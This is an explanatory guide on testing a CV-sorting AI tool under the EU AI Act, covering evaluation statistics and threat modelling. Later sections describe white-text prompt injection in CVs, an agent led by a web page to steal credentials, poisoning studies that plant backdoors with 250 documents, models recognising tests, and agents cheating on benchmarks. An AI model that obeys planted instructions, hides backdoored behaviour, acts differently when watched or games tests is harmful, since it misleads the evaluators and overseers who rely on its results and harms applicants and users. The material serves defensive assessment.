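Here τ_baseline is the level the provider claims in its documentation, δ is the drop from that level it will tolerate, and τ_floor is a minimum from published benchmarks or standards. With a floor of 90% and a δ of two percentage points, a tool that claims 94% must reach 92% on reformatted CVs, and one that claims 91% must reach 90%. The provider records all three values, so an assessor can dispute any of them. The floor is the weak point because it is meant to limit how far a provider can lower the requirement by claiming less, but for sorting CVs the provider may have to propose the floor itself until a suitable benchmark or standard exists.

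The referral rule has no tolerance, because a label on a file the tool could not read is a guess about someone's job prospects. Employers may object to the extra work, and applicants to the delay. The rule also needs to define "cannot read", with examples such as a password-protected file or a scan that yields no text. It will not catch the two-column CV, which the tool misreads without any sign of error.

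## Testing whether the system performs as intended

Under its specification, the recruitment tool must be at least 90% accurate, overall and for every group of applicants, and may lose at most two percentage points of accuracy when CVs are reformatted. A test on a sample of CVs can only estimate the tool's accuracy and this loss, so the provider has to work out how far off each estimate may be before deciding whether the tool has passed.

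### Test data that nobody has tuned on

A provider that rewrites the model's instructions until the tool scores well on 500 CVs has mostly learned how to score well on those 500. No formula can correct for this afterwards, so the provider needs to keep some data back. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends three separate sets. Developers study a handful of items by hand, adjust the system on a tuning set (typically 70–80% of the items), and use the remaining 20–30% once, for the final result. With 10,000 labelled CVs, that leaves at least 2,000 for the final test. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of cases matters more.

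A random split can still leak test data into the tuning set, because applicants often send nearly the same CV to several vacancies and the copies may land in different sets. The provider should keep all of one person's applications on the same side of the split. In a draft standard on robustness, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) similarly asks for test sets that are semantically independent of the training data, as far as is reasonably practical.

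The final test set should also be a random sample of the applications the tool will process, because every calculation below depends on this. If the provider picks only tidy CVs, the results may be precise but will apply only to tidy CVs.

### How many cases an accuracy claim needs

Score each CV 1 if the tool's label is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true accuracy is *p*, these scores have a mean of *p* and a variance of *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent scores has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root of that is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. When *n* is large, the average roughly follows a normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The true accuracy is unknown, so the measured accuracy *p̂* takes its place:

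margin = 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

If the tool labels 92% of 2,000 CVs correctly, the standard error is 0.61 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 90.8% to 93.2%. The whole interval lies above 90%, so the test supports the claim of 90% accuracy.

The result could easily have been less clear, because a tool with a true accuracy of 92% will score somewhat higher in some samples and lower in others. The provider should use a *power analysis* to calculate the tool's chance of passing before paying anyone to label CVs.

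| CVs in the test | Margin at 92% | Correct labels needed to show 90% | Chance of passing if the true accuracy is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 points | 95 | 18% |
| 500 | 2.4 points | 462 | about 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 918 | about 60% |
| 2,000 | 1.2 points | 1,825 | about 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.8 points | 4,541 | over 99% |

The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent. Suppose the 2,000 applications come from 40 vacancies, with 50 applicants each. If the tool misreads one vacancy's requirements, it will mislabel many of those applicants. This multiplies the variance of the accuracy estimate by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of applications per vacancy and ρ is the correlation between errors within a vacancy. A ρ of only 0.05 gives a factor of 3.45, which widens the margin from 1.2 points to 2.2. The interval then starts at 89.8%, so a score of 92% no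 longer shows that accuracy is at least 90%. Testing more CVs from the same 40 vacancies would help much less than testing fewer CVs from more vacancies. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes this correction among the well-established methods that evaluators skip when they report a single accuracy figure.

Running each of the 2,000 CVs five times shows how often the tool changes its answer on the same CV, but the sample is still 2,000 cases because no new applicants have been added. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. Repeated runs can remove almost all the uncertainty from the first estimate, but the second remains uncertain because only some questions were sampled. An employer cares about next year's applicants, so the provider should report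 the second estimate with its wider interval.

### Groups of applicants

If a group has only 100 applicants in the test and the tool labels 92 of them correctly, the margin of error is about 5.3 points and the interval runs from 86.7% to 97.3%. Because that range includes 90%, the test hasn't shown whether the tool is at least 90% accurate for this group.

The normal curve is also a poor approximation when a sample contains only eight errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of interval with fewer than a few hundred cases. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative that is more accurate in small samples, gives about 85% to 96% here. The conclusion is the same, but the interval starts nearly two percentage points lower.

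The provider can fix this by collecting more CVs from small groups. With about 1,500 per group, a tool with 92% accuracy would have an 80% chance of passing. The provider then has to weight the groups by their real share of applicants when it calculates overall accuracy. If one group supplies 90% of applicants and has 94% accuracy, and another supplies 10% and has 85%, the overall figure is 93.1%. If the provider tested equal numbers from each group and took an unweighted average, it would get 89.5%, and the tool would wrongly appear to fail.

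If every group must pass, a tool that is good enough for all of them can still fail the test. With ten groups, each with an independent 80% chance of passing, such a tool passes the whole test only 11% of the time. Some providers will respond by merging groups until the results look acceptable, which defeats the purpose of the requirement. It would be more honest to publish the interval for a small group and mark the claim "not shown".

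The same formula works for recall, with *n* as the number of qualified applicants. If 400 of the 2,000 applicants are qualified and the tool accepts 95% of them, the margin is 2.1 points.

### Failures that should almost never happen

The specification requires that the tool never label a file it cannot read. No finite test can show that the failure rate is zero, so the provider can only try to show that it is below some small number, such as 0.1%.

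If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *q*, the provider needs enough trials for a clean result to have at most a 5% chance if the rate were *q* or higher:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*)

For *q* = 0.001, this gives 2,994.2, so the provider needs 2,995 unreadable files, and the tool must refer every one to a person. The required number is approximately 3/*q*. The plan can allow for one failure, but the test then needs about 4,740 trials. The provider cannot add the extra 1,745 trials after seeing a failure and treat them as part of the original plan.

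The calculation assumes that the files are independent and resemble the unreadable files that real applicants send. Testing 100 copies each of 30 damaged scans is much closer to running 30 trials than 3,000. The test can also reject systems that meet the limit. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

### Reformatted CVs and other natural changes

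To measure the effect of layout, the provider takes the 2,000 CVs, converts each to two columns without changing the facts, and runs the tool on both versions. ISO's draft calls two inputs that differ only in the feature under test a *minimal pair*. Most pairs give the same result. Suppose the tool gets 70 CVs right only in the original layout and 40 right only in the new one. The new layout then causes a net loss of 30 correct results out of 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points.

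For each CV, let the difference be 1 if only the original is right, −1 if only the new version is right, and 0 otherwise. With *b* = 70 and *c* = 40, the mean difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 0.015. The mean of the squares is (*b* + *c*)/*n* = 0.055, because both 1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance is therefore 0.055 − 0.015² ≈ 0.0548. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard error of such a comparison as the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*, so:

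margin = 1.96 × √(0.0548/2,000) ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 point

The interval for the loss is about 0.5 to 2.5 points. It excludes zero, so the new layout clearly does some harm, but it extends above the two-point limit, so the test hasn't shown that the loss is within that limit. With the same rates, the provider would need about 8,400 CVs to show this, and fixing the text extraction might well take less work.

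Pairing made the margin smaller. Two separate samples of 2,000 CVs with the same accuracies would have had a margin of about 1.75 points, because difficult CVs would have fallen into one sample or the other by chance. The formula is still valid only if the pairs are independent and a reasonably large number of results changed. For paired pass-or-fail data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two counts and two to the total, though this makes almost no difference here.

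In small tests, the uncertainty can be larger than the effect. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared methods on 150 paired questions and got margins of 2.6 to 6.3 points. A provider with a test that size might report "no significant difference between layouts", but as *BudgetBench* (2026) points out, an interval that contains zero establishes neither equality nor equivalence. If the interval runs from −2 to 8, an eight-point loss remains possible.

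The net loss also hides how many applicants were affected. The tool gave 110 people, or 5.5%, a different label because of their layout. The 40 improvements offset most of the 70 losses in the average, but they don't help the people who lost out. The provider should report the improvements and losses separately.

Layout is only one natural disturbance. The CheckList method, which ISO's draft uses as an example, generates others automatically. For instance, it swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors and checks whether the output changes. These tests take little work because they need no correct labels. However, a tool that rejects everybody would pass them, so the provider should also test changes that ought to alter the label, such as deleting the payroll certificate. ISO also requires tests of meaningful combinations, so the provider should test a scanned, two-column CV with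 typing errors. Testing against applicants who choose disturbances to deceive the tool requires a different method.

### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series offers

ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, have written a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, an overview published as a technical report (ISO, 2021), sets out six steps: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcomes, interpret them, and decide whether the system has met the goals. It groups methods as statistical, formal or empirical, and recommends combining them because each covers only part of robustness. It leaves the organisation to set the thresholds.

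Part 2 covers *formal methods*, which use mathematics to prove a property for every input in a defined range. In an example from ISO (2023), the proof shows that a network still recognises a car in a photograph rotated by any angle up to five degrees. The guarantee applies only to that photograph. For CVs, even defining the range is hard, because nobody can list every way of laying out a work history.

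Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most useful for the recruitment tool. It covers how to measure a drop in performance, test the response to a particular disturbance, and choose data for either test. ISO still lists it as under development, and ISO's stage codes show that voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026.

All three parts deal with neural networks, but the tool's two-column error arises in the text extraction, which may be ordinary software. An assessor who tests only the language model on clean text will miss the error.

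### Drift and feedback loops

Job applications change over time even if the tool doesn't. A change in the mix of applications, such as a two-column template becoming popular, needs different tests from a change in the facts, such as a professional body renaming its payroll certificate.

The provider can estimate the effect of a new mix of layouts from results it already has. Suppose the tool has 92% accuracy on ordinary layouts and 40% on a troublesome one. If one CV in a thousand has the troublesome layout, overall accuracy is very close to 92%. If that share rises to 10%, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 40% = 86.8%. The provider can use this calculation before release to find how much the mix can shift before the tool misses its target. The calculation works only if accuracy within each layout stays the same, so it cannot predict the effect of a renamed certificate. To estimate effects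 like that, the provider should tune the tool only on older applications and test it on the most recent ones. If the tool scores clearly lower on the newer applications, its performance may already be slipping.

A provider can test for a feedback loop by repeatedly retraining two copies of the same tool. It retrains the first on the applicants whom recruiters interviewed after seeing that copy's labels, and the second on an equally large random sample of all applicants, labelled by people who read every CV in the sample. After each round, it tests both copies on the same held-out CVs. If recall for two-column CVs falls in the first copy but holds steady in the second, the tool's own choices are distorting its training. ISO's draft covers part of this by requiring organisations to test a continuously learning network on both the old and the updated data. That test still misses the problem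 if the updated data contain only applicants the tool labelled favourably.

### Testing the whole tool in use

Testing the model alone can miss faults elsewhere in the system, such as a file upload that cuts off the last page of a CV. The provider should therefore submit test CVs the way applicants do, with the same extraction program, instructions and model settings. It can then run a field trial, which ISO's overview defines as a trial in the situations for which the system is intended, possibly with a restricted group of users. For example, the tool could label applications for three months while recruiters read all of them and make their decisions without seeing the labels. This takes recruiters' time, but it is the only stage that measures wrongful rejections among real applicants before they affect anyone's chance of getting a job.

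Once recruiters see the labels, the provider should measure how they respond to them, including how many of the wrong favourable labels planted in the trial they overturn. Their review is an effective check if they overturn nearly all of these, but the provider cannot count it as a safeguard if they overturn hardly any. NIST announced a broader framework for assessing real-world outcomes, TEVV-Athlon, in August 2026.

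*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for resilience that fit this stage. One puts the tool under extreme load, such as all 5,000 applications arriving on the closing date. Another is *chaos engineering*, which means causing faults on purpose, for instance by cutting the connection to the model halfway through a batch. The paper also includes *calibration*, which means that about 90% of the labels to which the tool assigns 90% confidence should be right. Calibration matters if the tool uses its confidence to decide which CVs go to a person. The paper classes the human fallback as a control, which means an assessor checks that it is present. That is too lenient for the recruitment tool, and the provider should cut the connection and check whether the CVs reach anyone.

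### Fixing the pass rule beforehand

Choosing thresholds in advance, as Article 9 requires, does not settle whether the measured loss alone or its whole interval must fall within the threshold. The layout test measured a loss of 1.5 points, with an interval reaching 2.5, against a threshold of two. The tool passes under ISO's draft rule, which counts a system as robust if the measured loss is lower than the threshold. It fails if the whole interval must lie within the threshold. A provider that chooses between these rules after the test will choose the one that gives the result it wants.

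Comparing only the measured value is simple and cheap, and it doesn't fail a good tool just because a group is small. But it makes a poor tool more likely to pass when the test is small. If layout changes the result for 8% of CVs and the true loss is four points, a test on 100 CVs will measure a loss of two points or less about 30% of the time. With 2,000 CVs this would almost never happen. The interval is the fairer rule when the risk falls on applicants, who had no say in the sample size.

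The plan should also state the confidence level. The 1.96 in the formula leaves out 2.5% of the normal curve at each end. Only the lower end matters for a minimum requirement, so the rule gives 97.5% confidence. A provider that wants 95% can use 1.645, as long as it decides this before testing.

Retests also need a rule. A tool whose true accuracy is exactly 90% has roughly a 2.5% chance of passing one test. If the provider draws a fresh sample after each failure, the chance of passing within ten attempts is about 22%. The International Network recommends *preregistration*, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments before they start testing the model. For the recruitment tool, they would specify the test set, the groups, the layouts, the formulas and what happens after a failure.

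A provider comparing several candidate models should choose among them on the tuning set, then test only the winner on the final set. Otherwise the best score will partly reflect luck. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons.

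### Leaked test items

These formulas account for chance but not bias, so a biased test can give a wrong answer with a small margin of error. The best-documented bias is leakage, in which test questions enter a model's training data and the model repeats answers instead of working them out.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four publicly available base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, for leaked test items from 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced its complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, in one case with a typing error from the original.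 DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of them.

The researchers then marked every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The corrected scores may be too low, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, but the strict matching also misses paraphrases. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies from training data does not remove contamination, because a model may have seen text similar enough to point to the answer.

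Leakage can also show up as lower scores on altered questions. The same researchers ran two coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of the drop may be because the new versions are harder. A music task that specified no vocal ranges gave stronger evidence of leakage. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list the instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests checked.

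The remedy is to test on material the model cannot have seen. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on data it withholds from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. With applicants' permission, the provider of the recruitment tool can test it on CVs they wrote after the model's training ended, and have the model supplier agree not to train on them. Agents may also find answers during the test, so NIST suggests reviewing transcripts for cheating and closing the loopholes that allow it.

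### Wrong labels and unreliable graders

The recruiters who label the test CVs will make mistakes too. If they mislabel 5% of CVs at random, a tool with a true accuracy of 92% agrees with them on 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 87.8% of CVs, and fails. If the mistakes aren't random, the score can also be too high. For example, recruiters who see the tool's label before giving their own may copy its errors.

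Bad labels tend to show up as questions that strong systems get wrong and weak ones get right, or as disagreements among careful people. NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, and suggests using the estimates to find questions that may be faulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. People and models may struggle with different things, or the writers may have misjudged. This doesn't prove that any answer is wrong, so a person still has to check the suspicious questions. The provider should have a third recruiter review suspicious CVs, along with a random sample of the others, without seeing the tool's label. Checking only the cases the tool got wrong would inflate its score.

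If the tool also writes explanations for applicants, the provider may use another language model to grade thousands of them. The International Network advises checking such graders against human grades on a representative sample, and suggests *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the human grades to correct the machine's average. Suppose the grader approves 90% of 5,000 explanations. On another 300, graded by both the model and people, the model approves 270 and people approve 258. The model's approval rate is therefore four points too high, and the corrected figure is 86%.

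The margin of error depends mostly on the smaller sample, the 300 human grades. If the model grader and the people disagreed on 24 of the 300, the corrected figure has a margin of about 3.3 points. The human grades alone would have given a margin of 3.9 points, so adding 5,000 machine grades narrows it by only about 0.6 points. Model graders can replace much human work only if they agree with people very closely. The correction is also no longer valid if the provider changes the grader, its instructions or the kind of text it grades.

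### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer versions did better than older ones from the same company.

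Evidence that models can recognise tests leaves open whether they use this ability or act on it. The evidence on whether it affects their behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers added or removed reasoning about being in a test. In one, this changed how often a model took covert actions, but in another, on open-weight reasoning models, it had at most small effects on the answers. Searching a model's written reasoning for words like "test" is not enough to detect such awareness, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it studied distinguished internally between tests and real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because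 the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

When a model suspects it is being tested, whether the result applies to real use depends on what made it suspicious. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates cues in the task from cues in the artificial surroundings. If an odd request makes a model suspicious, the same request from a real user would probably do so too, so the result still applies. A fake company with empty folders is a worse problem because real users don't have one. Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports earlier work in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage by Gemini agents to nearly zero.

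One correction is to test models on replayed real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases to forecast how often new models would misbehave. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism*, models suspect a test in such replays about as often as they do in real traffic. But the forecasting study excluded business customers and traffic from other companies' software, so its forecasts are weak evidence of how a recruitment tool would behave.

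The provider can run its own check with minimal pairs by submitting the same CVs once under names like "Test Candidate 14" and once under realistic names, then comparing the labels with the formula for paired results. The check takes little effort, so it is worth running even though a sorting tool probably won't behave better when it is being tested. If the labels differ, the provider should discard the results from the artificial names and repeat the test with realistic CVs submitted through the normal application form.

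### Why a pass covers only what was tested

Even a sound test result applies only to the version tested and the conditions of the test. That version includes more than the model's weights. ISO's draft warns that moving a network to different hardware can change its numerical precision and therefore its robustness, and it tells organisations to recheck the thresholds. The International Network notes that two companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one compresses the weights to save memory. A provider that tests a model through one supplier and sells it through another has therefore tested a different system from the one its customers use.

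The law may not require a new test after such a change. Paul and Nandy, whose financial chatbot got worse as its document collection changed, point out that rebuilding such a collection doesn't clearly count as a substantial modification, so it may not trigger a new legal assessment. The same problem arises for the recruitment tool whenever someone edits the model's instructions or updates the text extraction.

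The test report should record the model version and supplier, the instructions and settings, the version of every other program involved, the test set and its dates, and the logs of each run. After a change to any component, the provider can rerun the old test set to check whether anything broke. But once developers have used the old results to repair the tool, the provider needs fresh CVs to make a new accuracy claim, because the old set has become tuning data.

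The 92% accuracy figure applies only to the jobs, layouts and mix of applicants that the provider sampled, so an employer that wants to sort applications from warehouse workers has no figure for that use.

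## Identifying who could compromise the system, and how

The provider measured the recruitment tool's 92% accuracy on CVs from applicants who were not trying to fool it. Before testing the tool against people who are, the provider needs a *threat model*, which is a written account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, what access they have and what they could achieve. Without one, its testers will try the attacks they happen to know about, and nobody will be able to tell which ones they left out.

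The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a procedure for identifying threats to an AI system. Their draft standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is meant to support Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act and could become a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it works out the system's circumstances, then its vulnerabilities, then the threats that could exploit them, and finally the risks. Looking for vulnerabilities before threats is sensible, because a provider knows its own software better than it knows its potential attackers. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, so its wording may change.

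The draft covers only AI-specific security problems. It leaves stolen passwords and unpatched servers to conventional security standards, so a provider that uses only the draft will have an incomplete threat model.

### Circumstances and assets

CEN and CENELEC distinguish between a system's *environment* and its *circumstances*. The environment is the system's lasting physical, digital and organisational surroundings, and circumstances are short-term conditions that create or shape a risk. The recruitment tool's environment includes the employer's application website. A circumstance might be a well-paid vacancy that closes on Friday and attracts 2,000 people. More applicants than usual then have a reason to cheat, and recruiters have less time to look closely at each application.

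The provider can identify the system's assets by following one CV through it. In the recruitment pipeline that Punzi and colleagues describe, software extracts the text, converts it into numbers for comparison with the job description, scores the applicant and produces a shortlist. A person then makes the final decision. The recruitment tool has fewer stages than this pipeline but still has many assets to protect.

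If the provider rents the model, the supplier holds the weights and original training data, and the provider usually can't inspect either. The provider has training data of its own only if it retrains the model on past applications. The provider's *system instructions* are the same text it sends to the model with each CV. They mainly need protection against alteration, though an applicant who obtained a copy could also use it to rehearse an attack.

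The provider can create new assets by adding features. If the tool looks up each certificate in a list of recognised qualifications, anyone who can edit that list can make an unqualified applicant appear qualified without touching the CV or the model. If the tool can send email, its mailbox is an asset too. Logs are easy to forget, but an intruder may want them because they may contain a copy of every CV and the evidence of any attack.

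The provider may also hold records of applicants' ethnicity or disabilities so that it can check accuracy for each group. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) derives a list of risks from Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and traces the leakage, misuse and unauthorised access of sensitive information to Article 10, which covers data. A provider that builds its asset list from Article 15 alone could easily overlook these records.

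### Weaknesses in the tool

The tool's central weakness is that the model receives the provider's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text and has to infer which words to follow as instructions. The text extraction program makes this worse by not marking white text as hidden. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, which would show the provider that both the model and the extraction program contribute to the problem.

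Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a system to resist attackers who exploit any of its vulnerabilities, but the specific measures, such as those against data poisoning, are for "AI specific vulnerabilities", a term the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when the model was replaced with a program that follows rules written by people.

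A program that searches CVs for keywords would ignore a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, so that weakness is specific to AI. But the same program would still receive the scrambled text of a two-column CV, and the words "payroll certificate" in white text would still fool it. By this test, those two weaknesses aren't specific to AI, so they fall outside the draft standard, although the Act still covers attackers who exploit them.

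The answer can depend on the imagined replacement, since a better rule-based program might discard white text. The test still helps divide the work. An AI team that follows the draft standard may leave text extraction to the ordinary security team, which may never have heard of the two-column flaw.

### Classes of attack

Two American catalogues can help a provider check that it hasn't missed a kind of attack. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, last revised in 2025, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which arranges techniques by stage of attack and includes case studies. The table matches the classes in Article 15 and the draft standard with their nearest equivalents in these catalogues.

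| Attack | Part attacked | Property usually lost | Nearest class in NIST's taxonomy | Nearest technique in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data the model learns from | Integrity, sometimes availability | Poisoning | Poisoning of training data |
| Model poisoning | Pre-trained components used in training | Integrity | Model poisoning, supply chain attack | Supply chain compromise, model manipulation |
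| Adversarial example (model evasion) | Input | Integrity | Evasion | Evasion |
| Confidentiality attack | Training data, weights or system instructions | Confidentiality | Privacy attack | Exfiltration through the model's interface |
| Direct prompt injection | Input supplied by the user | Integrity | Direct prompting attack | Direct prompt injection |
| Indirect prompt injection | Documents or web pages the model reads | Integrity, and confidentiality if the system can send data out | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |

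Unlike Article 15, the draft standard names prompt injection, and it distinguishes the direct and indirect forms by who supplies the instructions. The white text in a CV is indirect prompt injection, because the recruiter is the tool's user and the instruction arrives inside a document. If the provider added a chatbot for applicants, typing the same words into it would be direct injection. A filter on uploaded files would catch only the indirect form.

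Some of the draft's threat categories have awkward boundaries. CEN and CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, whereas Article 15 covers any input designed to make the model err. A CV completely rewritten to mislead the model would fit the Act's wording better than the draft's. The draft also extends data poisoning to documents that a system retrieves during use. If someone plants a page in the tool's list of recognised qualifications, the page could count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A provider could reasonably classify a planted false fact as poisoning and a planted instruction as injection, as long as it lists the threat somewhere.

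NIST separates predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative ones, which produce content. The recruitment tool uses a generative model for a predictive task, so its provider needs both parts of the taxonomy. For generative systems, NIST adds the attacker goal of getting a model to do things its developer has restricted, as in a jailbreak. This goal doesn't fit neatly under confidentiality, integrity or availability.

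NIST's taxonomy is better for checking that the list of attacks is complete, and ATLAS is better for working out what an attacker would do before and after the main step. For example, an applicant might study the provider's help pages, try several versions of a CV on a similar model, submit one, and later share the successful version. A class name such as "indirect prompt injection" covers only the submission. The provider should still use Article 15's terms in the documents it gives the authorities, because an assessor will look for them.

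Any list of attack classes can miss attacks that unfold gradually. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise Article 15's list for concentrating on tampering with data, models or inputs at specific points. They worry that someone might steer an agent through a series of individually harmless actions. This risk matters little for a tool that returns one label per CV, but would matter more if the tool exchanged emails with applicants for several weeks.

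### How much access an attacker needs

An attacker can hide an instruction in a CV with no more access than any job applicant has. Attacks on agents can require equally little access. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case in which hidden instructions on a website prompted Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code and send them out. The attackers only needed control of a web page, because the agent already had access to the credentials and code.

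Poisoning a model's original training data seems much harder, because the attacker has to influence a vast collection of text. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data or on their absolute number. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they describe training 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with proportionally more text for larger models. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training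 data to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The team measured how much the trigger raised *perplexity*, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet both learned the backdoor about equally well.

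The pattern also held for other behaviours. The team resumed training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained the finished model further) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. These are good checks on the main finding, but the same team ran them, so they aren't independent replications.

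Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 web pages can take over a leading model. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, and many commercial models are far larger. They tested simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, and leave open whether more complex ones need more examples. Their attacker could place any text in the training set, while a real one has to get past the developer's filters. Most importantly, they did not test whether backdoors from the original training survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor, and earlier studies of whether backdoors persist are inconclusive.

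The finding means that if the provider retrains its model on past applications, it can't dismiss poisoning with the common reassurance that only a tiny percentage of the CVs could be suspect. In a set of a million CVs, 0.1% is 1,000 documents.

Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Spot checks are less likely to find the poisoned documents in a larger dataset. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would contain about 155 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. If 250 CVs were planted in a retraining set of 100,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one, but would still have to recognise it as planted.

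Poisoning a general-purpose model is an impractical way for a single applicant to get an interview. The applicant would have to publish the poisoned documents, hope that the right supplier collected them, and wait for the new model to reach the tool. It takes only a minute to hide instructions in the application as white text.

### Who counts as unauthorised

Article 15(5) protects systems against "unauthorised third parties", a term the Act does not define. Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties". CEN and CENELEC use the article's phrase in their introduction but take their definition of AI cybersecurity from the recital. Nolte and colleagues use both phrases without settling who counts as unauthorised. The difference could matter for an applicant who tries white text out of curiosity, since that person lacks permission but may not be malicious. The article should prevail, because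 recitals explain a law and do not bind in the same way.

If permission applies to acts as well as to people, an applicant who is allowed to submit a CV is still unauthorised to direct the model. The applicant is also very probably a third party, because they are outside the relationship between the provider and the employer.

A paying user is harder to classify. A chatbot's customer is allowed to send prompts, but the terms of service usually forbid attempts to remove the safeguards. A jailbreak therefore exceeds the customer's permission, but a customer who has a contract with the provider is not a third party in the ordinary sense.

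Lawyers classify such attacks differently. Nolte and colleagues treat accidental causes as a matter of robustness and deliberate ones as a matter of cybersecurity, and they consider jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity. Gardhouse and colleagues use "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the customer is a user or a third party.

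Whether jailbreaks by customers fall under paragraph 4 or paragraph 5 could change how much the law requires. Nolte and colleagues point out that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults under paragraph 4, but only "resilient" to attacks under paragraph 5. They think the standard for attacks may be lower because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own system. If jailbreaks by customers came under paragraph 4, a provider might owe more protection against its customers than against strangers, which the legislature seems unlikely to have wanted. But if they come only under paragraph 5 and customers aren't third parties, paragraph 5's opening sentence doesn't cover them. A cautious provider would document its resistance to jailbreaks under both paragraphs until a court or the Commission decides.

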